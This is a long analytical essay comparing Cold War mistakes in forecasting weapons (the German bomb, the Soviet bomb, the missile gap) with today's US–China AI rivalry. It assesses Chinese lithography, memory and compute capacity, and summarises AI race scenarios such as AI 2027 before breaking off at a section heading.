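Later records show that American scientists and officials made three mistaken forecasts about rivals' weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. They feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was not building, expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came, and predicted dozens of Soviet missiles for each one that existed. The United States built more weapons after each mistake, including its underestimate of the Soviet bomb program.

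### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would use its head start to build a weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a warning to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft. Nobody had a reliable date for a German bomb. The scientists reasoned from Germany's lead in fission research and from what Hitler might do with even a brief monopoly. This fear was the key motive for most of those who pressed for and worked on an American bomb, according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

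Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb programme. The American effort became the Manhattan Project that same year and cost about $2 billion, nearly all of it spent after Germany, the only feared competitor, had dropped out. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes the project as resting on a mistake. That seems too harsh for the early years, since in 1939 Germany was the country most likely to build a bomb, and coming second to Hitler could have been catastrophic.

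The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had faded. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that the Germans were far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to go home because his reason for being there was gone, but almost no one followed him. By the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, the project had other purposes, such as ending the war with Japan, and correcting the forecast did not stop it. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb that year, so the effort to beat Germany to the bomb helped start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

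### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence made the opposite error about Stalin's atomic programme. Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the forecasts of the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947. In October 1946 the Office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted there would be one before 1953 and thought one before 1951 almost impossible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" one. Analysts repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

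Analysts forecasting the first Soviet atomic test used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans took another 31 months to reach their first test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit. Their estimate left out what the Soviets had gained from spies, captured German scientists and published American reports, and from knowing that a bomb could work.

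The analysts also overestimated how much a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviet program. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the world's known high-grade uranium ore, and from 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Soviet ore was often only 1–2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the best foreign ore. But Soviet miners had found usable deposits in the Urals, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence of them.

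Indirect evidence came from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States then made 3–5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set the inference aside because they had estimated that the Soviet Union had too little ore to fuel them.

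Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking also start from inputs that the United States and its allies control, so forecasters could make the same mistake if they trust an estimate of the bottleneck over signs of production. The bottleneck may still matter. Steury agrees that poor ore handicapped the Soviet programme, and without the export limits the Soviet bomb might have come even sooner.

It is less clear that the late date made Washington complacent. The Office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none dealt mainly with the Soviet bomb. But its analysts were also busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections, so neglect may have caused the bad forecast rather than resulted from it. Some officials prepared anyway, including Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted a way to detect foreign tests. The National Security Archive reports that an interim monitoring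 network was running routinely by the spring of 1949.

The surprise led the United States to speed up its own weapons programs. In January 1950 President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, which Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists had opposed. In April, NSC 68, a government planning paper, identified 1954 as the year when Soviet bombs could do the United States critical damage, and called for a large military build-up before then.

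The same officials considered and rejected a preventive war. The idea had advocates throughout the American atomic monopoly, and some became more outspoken after it ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly proposed a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The Korean War had begun in June, so the Soviet test alone does not explain these statements.

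Bas and Coe's model of preventive war, in which a state waits until its rival seems close to success, fits part of this history. The American government expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, so it had little reason to attack in 1949 and did not notice when its chance to strike first passed. Even a correct forecast might not have led to war, because moral objections and the small American stock of bombs were also reasons for restraint. The Soviet Union could not credibly promise not to exploit the bomb once it had one, but this commitment problem did not decide the outcome.

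### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had expected the first handful of usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. They then moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to a CIA summary, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. They judged in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviets could have 500 missiles two or at most three years later.

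Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet rockets worked, but not of how many the Soviets would build. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares the US intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
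| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but huge, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed mass deployment would follow.

For a long time, the lack of visible missiles did not lead forecasters to correct their estimates of the Soviet force. In a November 1958 paper, CIA analysts argued that even a programme aiming at 500 missiles would probably have produced too little activity so far for them to detect. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Spy planes had not covered much of the country, so people who believed the estimates could suppose that the missiles were somewhere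 else. But the CIA's specialists were uneasy, because a force of that size might need half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

The number of test flights was a better clue. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 by the summer of 1959 but counted 25, and concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. The agencies accepted this but kept their high forecasts. British analysts made more accurate forecasts from much the same evidence, which suggests that American assumptions were partly to blame for the overestimates.

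U.S. intelligence agencies got their first usable satellite photographs in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, told them that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. By September 1961 the agencies had enough evidence to lower their estimate. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* put the force at 10–25 launchers, which was still more than the true number.

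The Bulletin article argues that the American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs, leaving presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and that better intelligence could have delayed these weapons. They would probably have come anyway, since President Eisenhower had made the first American ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The false forecast more plausibly affected how many missiles the United States built and how fast. The build-up continued after the forecast was corrected, eventually reaching 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. By 1962 the United States was ahead in missiles, and some historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba that year partly to narrow the gap.

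### Who gained from the forecasts

The missile gap was useful to American generals and politicians, and to Khrushchev. Air Force generals cited the Soviet threat when they attacked Eisenhower's defence policy, often with the support of Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign even though, according to Military Wiki, CIA director Allen Dulles had briefed him and Johnson on the conflicting estimates in July. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA's analysts believed him.

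The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which in Parkinson and Potter's view served the short-term interests of the armed services. The Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy expected 200. The lower forecast was more accurate, but it also suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. A forecaster with an interest in the result may therefore be right, but that interest is a reason to ask for better evidence. In September 1961, the Air Force had the new photographs but still estimated the current Soviet force at about 50 ICBMs, citing among other things the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy.

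In a 1968 review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA's Howard Stoertz concluded that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The estimates were secret, but both critics and defenders of the government used the gist of them in public. Secrecy made corrections hard to believe. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, he explained that the intelligence agencies now judged what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The new method was better, but Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a Senate hearing by demanding to know why the standard had changed.

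### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gates's distinction also applies to AI. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so an official who treats them as a forecast of what China will do repeats the error of 1957.

Several writers use these cases as warnings. Belfield urges people to check that they are in an AI race before they speed up. *Narratives as Catalysts of Catastrophic Trajectories*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens the 1939 letter to Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for building AGI before China does. Some Americans now call for a Manhattan Project for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats the bomb more broadly as a reference case for transformative technology, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one and their results can be compared.

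A few cases that are famous because the forecasts failed can't show how often the fear of a race is mistaken. The Soviet bomb is also a counterexample to Belfield's warning, because the rival was real and closer to a bomb than Washington thought. An American government could overestimate and underestimate China at the same time. It might believe that Chinese companies are racing to build superintelligence when they are not, and also overestimate how long a lack of foreign tools will hold back Chinese chipmaking. It would then hurry towards the milestone while counting on a lead in compute that was about to disappear.

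Missile launchers were large and fixed, so about a year of satellite photographs settled most of the argument. Analysts can count AI chips, but chips are an input, as uranium was, and the 1940s estimates show how misleading it can be to count inputs. Nuclear tests also leave debris in the air, whereas a company could automate its coding without any outward sign. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and test, so Americans can learn more about those systems than the CIA knew about Soviet rockets in 1959, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about what companies have not released.

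Private companies also build most advanced AI, so they now supply forecasts, as the armed services once did. Rendall and colleagues compare the American technology industry's lobbying about China with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force had to defend its numbers in secret committees where other agencies saw the evidence, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own progress. They can predict early milestones to attract investors and cite a Chinese threat to argue against regulation. As with the armed services in 1960, having reasons to exaggerate does not prove them wrong.

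An article in Lawfare rejects the race metaphor. It argues that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Work on the first atomic bomb did have a finish line, a successful explosion, but knowledge also leaked. The Soviet Union built its bomb partly with what it had learned from the American one.

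## When China could make advanced AI chips on its own

One advanced chip made with Chinese tools would not end the American lead in compute the way one Soviet test ended the American atomic monopoly, because companies train and run AI on hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The importance of a Chinese breakthrough therefore depends on which of four stages it reaches. The first is a prototype machine that does part of its job in a laboratory. The second is a working chip, which shows that the whole process can succeed once. The third, which chip self-sufficiency requires, is volume production, when factories make good chips by the hundred thousand on machines that run day and night. The fourth is parity in total compute, when the chips China makes in a year can do as much computing as those made by American companies and their suppliers.

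China is further along in some steps of the production chain than in others. A factory can't run if any step is missing, so when China could make advanced AI chips on its own depends on the step where its progress is slowest.

### DUV machines and repeated patterning

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres (nm). The number is more a label than a measurement, but a lower number means more transistors in the same area. SMIC reached 7 nm in 2022 by repeated patterning, which means exposing the same layer of a chip several times. In April 2026 The Korea Herald reported that Chinese companies claimed to be close to 3 nm with this method, but that most of their advanced production was still around 7 nm. By then, Samsung and TSMC were moving to 2 nm.

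SMIC makes these chips on ASML's DUV machines, so they don't show that China could make them without foreign tools. The closest Chinese substitute is an immersion DUV machine from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. Immersion machines print finer lines by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, Aishengna planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 for SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers. At the end of July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five.

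ASML makes about 130 machines a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Aishengna's 25 machines over two years would equal about ten weeks of that output. They are also much less capable than ASML's. The best Chinese DUV machine before them came from Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose teams have since joined Aishengna. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* compares it to a model that ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm chips. SMIC might fit it into a 28 nm process by 2027, but getting below 10 nm would take a redesigned machine and several more years.

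James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, estimates that China will have its first viable domestic machine capable of 7 nm in 2038. That may be too pessimistic, since Chinese engineers can take apart the ASML machines they already own. But Chinese toolmakers have missed many deadlines. In The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*, an industry expert said that SMEE, another company whose staff joined Aishengna, had spent about ten years promising a 28 nm machine "in half a year". The most advanced machine it had put into series production was 90 nm.

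SMEE has done better with dry machines, which use no water and print the coarser layers that every chip needs. In November 2026 it showed a new generation of them and said such machines had processed more than 10 million wafers, according to the Russian report *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026).

Chipmakers also need time to test new machines. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* gives 18 to 24 months for qualifying a new etching tool (which carves the pattern into a layer) or deposition tool (which adds the next layer) on an advanced production line. If lithography machines take as long, the first five from Aishengna would be ready in the first half of 2028, and those built in 2027 would follow in 2029.

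Chinese companies are much stronger in other tools. They made about 35% of the equipment installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. For older generations of chips, the Chinese share is 50–60% in etching and 20–30% in deposition, but Tom's Hardware puts it below 5% in lithography. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, the three largest American toolmakers still earned $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, much of it on machines shipped from Singapore and Malaysia.

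### Yield and quantity

Repeated patterning lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each extra step spoiled 1% of the chips, 40 extra steps would leave 67% of them working. If each spoiled 2%, 45% would still work.

The Insider's expert says making 5–7 nm chips without EUV costs several times as much as with it. An industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work". That is true for a company selling phones, but a government that thought AI chips would decide its future could pay the extra cost. Slow production and low yield would still limit how many chips its machines could make.

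Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* describes how SMIC's yields limit Huawei's supply of usable processors. It cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Huawei could make 200,000 to 300,000 high-end AI chips in 2025.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Jacobs describes the project, which Huawei coordinates, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team included former ASML engineers working under false names. They used parts from older ASML machines, some bought through intermediaries, and about 100 young engineers took apart EUV and DUV equipment to copy the components. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of the report it had not made a working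 chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype came sooner than outsiders expected. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive Christophe Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. He may have meant a machine fit for sale, but the episode shows that China can hide a large project for most of a year.

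Chinese progress has also been slower than some early reports suggested. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, repeated reports that Huawei aimed for 5 nm production with its EUV machine by 2026 and volume production by 2027. But in October 2026 the Korean press still reported that the Shenzhen machine had not produced a working chip.

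Even if the prototype makes a chip in 2028, China will not be able to build many copies of the machine while the design depends on salvaged foreign parts. Volume production requires Chinese versions of every important component, especially the light source and mirrors.

### The light source

In the established design for an EUV light source, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Each droplet turns into plasma, a hot ionized gas, which emits EUV light. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype source of this kind. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports the company's claims of more than 15 watts of EUV light, over 100 hours of continuous operation and about 90% Chinese components. The company expects to bring it to market in three to five years.

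ASML's latest production machines use 600-watt sources and process about 220 wafers an hour, according to Jacobs's *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*. If speed fell in proportion to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would process five or six wafers an hour, even with mirrors as good as ASML's.

The light source seems to fall short mainly because its laser is weak. 배 reports in the Korean article *中 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년* that the laser's power is 1,000 watts, of which just over 2% becomes EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 600 watts of EUV light would require a laser of about 30,000 watts. ASML's German supplier already delivers several tens of thousands of watts to the tin, according to Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp*. A stronger laser also produces more heat and more tin debris near the mirrors, so the company can't simply scale up its design.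 Its high-power version has so far passed only a proof of principle.

China doesn't have to match ASML's newest machines to begin volume production. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* notes that ASML used 250-watt light sources for volume production in 2018. Langdao Silex would still need about 17 times its present power to reach that level. ASML plans to offer 1,000-watt sources before 2030.

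A second Chinese start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026 to develop its own light source. Its prototype can help inspect chips for defects and test light-sensitive coatings, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), but it is a long way from an industrial machine. The funding is small for the task, since a single ASML EUV machine costs $200 million to $300 million. The main Chinese effort is state-backed and involves thousands of engineers.

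### Mirrors and the rest of the machine

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including the glass in ordinary lenses. EUV machines therefore work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each coated with up to 100 very thin layers of silicon and molybdenum. Every mirror loses some of the light. If each reflected 70%, ten in a row would pass on less than 3%, which is one reason the source has to be so strong.

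The mirrors also have to be very smooth, with a surface roughness of no more than 20 picometres in ASML's newest machines, according to Hardwareluxx. If such a mirror were enlarged to the size of the Earth, its highest bumps would be less than a metre tall. The German company Zeiss takes months to make and align its mirrors for ASML. In early 2025 the Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads the Chinese work, combined EUV light with a functioning optical system, but one of Reuters's sources said it still trailed Zeiss in accuracy and consistency.

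An EUV factory also needs masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), pellicles (thin films that keep dust off them) and coatings that react to EUV light. All of these have to work together. James puts the Chinese share of the coating market below 1% even for the older immersion machines.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that China could stage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for volume production within a decade. In October, after the light source was shown, experts quoted by the same newspaper again doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. Ahn thought the announcements were partly meant to persuade Western governments that export controls were useless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University suggested a more ordinary motive, since state-funded projects must show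 results and attract new money.

In September 2026 an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* put China 22 years behind ASML. ASML took 14 years to get from that stage to the 250-watt production machines of 2018. At the same pace China would reach that point in 2040, and at twice the pace in 2033. American analysts dated the Soviet bomb in the same way, and it came sooner than they predicted. China shares some of the Soviet advantages, since it knows that EUV works and has hired people who built the machines, so 2033 seems more plausible than 2040. But a few bombs were enough to change the balance of power, while a chip factory needs machines that almost never stop, so volume production by 2030 would require nearly everything to go right.

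### Memory and design software

Estimates differ on whether high-bandwidth memory is where China is closest to catching up or where it is stuck. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind. According to the report, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the leading Chinese maker, is shipping memory in 2026 equivalent to what SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, and plans the next generation for 2027.

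The quantity of memory is a harder problem than its quality, which is what Futurum compared. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses eight stacks of memory. Making two million such chips a year would take 16 million working stacks. Tom's Hardware reports that export controls on memory limit how many chips Huawei can finish even when it has the processors.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, is more pessimistic about Huawei's prospects. In September 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. The 2028 figure will be too low if CXMT delivers the memory Futurum expects in large quantities. Later generations of memory may be harder for CXMT to make, because Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use EUV machines to help make theirs.

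Chip designers also need electronic design automation, software that turns a circuit design into detailed manufacturing instructions and predicts how the chip will behave. Huawei plans to remove American components, including this software, from its whole supply chain. CSIS considers replacing the design software harder than Huawei's earlier replacement of the Android phone system, which could draw on open-source code. Good design software contains models of each manufacturing process, built from decades of factory experience.

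In March 2026, the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several other Chinese chip companies named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment as the three areas where American controls had hurt most. They described China's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for a single national effort. They may have had reason to stress these weaknesses because they wanted public money, but their admission is still evidence against more triumphant Chinese claims.

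### The gap in total compute

Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so comparisons with Nvidia have to account for both the quality and the quantity of chips, as Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Analysts take the performance of each planned chip from the two companies' published roadmaps, multiply it by the number the company will probably make, and compare the totals.

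*China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best-known comparison of this kind, was published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It deliberately favours Huawei by assuming that the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (twice the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

A newer estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, uses the Nvidia B300 chip as its unit. Its figures for 2026, as cited by the Hudson Institute, are 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei.

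| Estimate | What it compares | 2026 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFR, made in 2025 | Huawei's output with Nvidia's | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Huawei's output with Nvidia's | Under 4% | About 1% by 2028 without foreign memory |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Hudson Institute | Huawei's output with all American output | 1–2% | No estimate |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they share some inputs, such as Huawei's roadmap, and leave out other Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips. That count is several times the SemiAnalysis figure for Huawei's high-end chips, but it includes weak chips and strong ones equally. Even if adding the other companies tripled the Chinese total, that total would be only a few percent of the American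 one.

In CFR's comparison, Huawei's share falls even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. If Huawei's chips get no worse, Nvidia's total must grow at least twelvefold in those two years. The forecast therefore depends as much on Nvidia keeping to its roadmap as on Huawei's difficulties. CFR adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This makes sense only if the increase is measured from 2025's 800,000 chips. Huawei would then make 80 million chips, which would equal 40% of Nvidia's total if four million equal 2%.

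The gap between individual chips is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that the best Western chip has about three times the computing speed of Huawei's 910C, down from a roughly tenfold gap in 2018. The Hudson Institute puts the current gap at five to eight times and says it could widen to 17 times by 2027. The estimates differ partly because Nvidia has released faster chips since Epoch's comparison. According to TrendForce, Huawei plans no chip better than Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, until the end of 2027.

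### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can use far more compute than China makes. They bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before the United States tightened export controls, and since December 2025 the US government has again allowed some sales of the H200. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. More than half of China's total would be chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. The projection is out of date because it included deliveries that later rules interrupted, and it left out smuggled chips.

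In September 2026 Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be about 75,000 chips. If most were recent models, this route would have supplied roughly as much compute as the lower estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

Renting compute from the cloud could matter even more. The May 2026 analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. About 20 million H100-equivalents came onto the market from 2022 through 2025, and about 9 million are available for anyone to rent. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of those, they would have 900,000. Huawei's entire 2026 output would be less than 500,000, even if one B300 counts as three H100s.

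Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out unless it requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Counting chips in H100-equivalents also overstates the power of those that spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, because the unit measures only peak calculating speed.

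Rented and smuggled chips can shrink the American lead when a milestone arrives, but they don't bring China closer to making its own advanced chips. The United States could try to cut off rentals within days of deciding that a milestone was near. It couldn't take back smuggled chips, though they would age without replacements.

### Whom time favours

Those who think time favours China point to its steady progress with known designs. China has to reproduce EUV and stacked memory rather than invent them, and it has plenty of money. A state fund has about $47.5 billion for semiconductors and has shifted new investment towards lithography and design software. Revenue at Naura, China's broadest toolmaker, rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Soha reports that the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for wafer-making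 equipment to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028.

China might also find a way around the obstacles. CSIS notes that China came to lead in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. It could look for training methods that need less compute, spread training over several data centres, or make EUV light with an electron beam instead of tin droplets. CSIS adds that China could bet heavily on the wrong technology.

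CSIS also makes the opposing argument, that the frontier moves too fast for a constrained producer to keep up. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and CSIS cites experts who think a single leading model could require millions by 2030. China could gather 100,000 chips for one company, and perhaps several hundred thousand, from stockpiles, smuggling and its own factories, but that would not be enough if a leading model required millions.

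Both sides can be right, since they measure different things. Chinese factories may catch up in technology while China's share of world compute falls, because American companies are buying chips so quickly. If Huawei makes 2% as much compute as the United States in 2026, its output would have to grow fiftyfold relative to the American total to reach parity. That would take between five and six years if Chinese output grew by twice the American factor every year (for example, sixfold while the American total tripled), and almost ten years at one and a half times the American factor. For now, the estimates show the ratio of Chinese to American compute falling.

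This could change if American growth slows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the leading AI companies can expand quickly for a few more years by taking a larger share of existing compute, but that further growth would require an economic transformation. If AI causes one, the United States could keep extending its lead. Otherwise, American spending will eventually level off while Chinese factories are still improving. The American lead will therefore probably grow until about 2030 and may shrink afterwards, though when it starts to shrink depends as much on American investment as on Chinese lithography.

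The amount of compute the milestone takes also matters. Huawei's output for 2026, gathered in one place, might be enough for one very large training run. A Chinese company could then build an automated coder soon after an American company does, especially if it had stolen the method. But with far fewer chips, it could fall behind in the research that followed.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. At either date, China would have at best its first working EUV chips, and would still depend on ASML's older machines and on whatever it could import or rent. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, China would have had more than twenty years to finish its own EUV machines, and even the sceptics quoted here do not rule out that it could do so by then. China's position is hardest to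 predict for October 2032, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system. By then China might be making EUV chips in volume or still be repairing its first machines, and Ahn's forecast implies that the second is more likely.

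## Scenarios in which the AI milestone comes first

Scenario writers describe one possible future step by step, with dates, actors and quantities, and have to explain how each event leads to the next. A writer who imagines China stealing an AI system in a certain month must also explain why the system's owner had not protected it by then and which chips China would run it on. Readers can then check whether each step follows from the last and which steps depend on the date of the milestone.

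Readers can't tell from a scenario how likely its events are. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance.

Two prominent scenarios place powerful AI in 2027 or 2028, when China would almost certainly still depend on foreign chips or chipmaking tools. They are *AI 2027*, from April 2025, and a paper that the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026. Such scenarios can affect the rivalry they describe because officials read them. Rodriguez and Cox report that the American vice president, JD Vance, read *AI 2027*.

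### From a chip shortage to the superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they found the result plausible. In their scenario, the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent lead AI development in the United States and China respectively. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to three million Nvidia H100 chips, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's.

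This starting point was partly right. The gap between the models in the story is close to the seven months that the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026. But the story has Huawei's chips adding the equivalent of 800,000 H100s to China's total in a year, far more than later estimates of Huawei's real output. China probably depends more on imported, smuggled and rented chips than it does in the story.

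Because of the chip shortage, the fictional Chinese leader decides to pool the country's AI research. Companies share their ideas and then merge their best teams under DeepCent, and more than 80% of the country's new chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Pooling partly makes up for the shortage, because American chips are divided among competing companies. By August 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute and China holds 10%, but OpenBrain, the leading American project, holds only 20%, about twice as much as China's project.

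Chinese spies, meanwhile, want to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. Stealing the current model, Agent-1, could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. If they wait, they could get a better model but might find it too well guarded. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of research into better training methods. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an insider's credentials give the thieves access to 25 servers, and they copy 4% of the model from each, finishing in less than two hours.

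The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because Tianwan is cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Research into training methods speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need compute and the copies have poor research taste. The overall pace of AI progress only doubles, since about half of that progress comes from adding compute.

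Both governments become truly alarmed only in August. By then AI makes OpenBrain's research into training methods 25 times as fast as humans alone could manage, and China's ten times as fast. DeepCent is two months behind, but at OpenBrain's pace two months equals about four years of ordinary research. If the lead shrinks, the White House plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The White House also asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China proposes arms control, but American diplomats are not interested.

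### The choice to race or slow down

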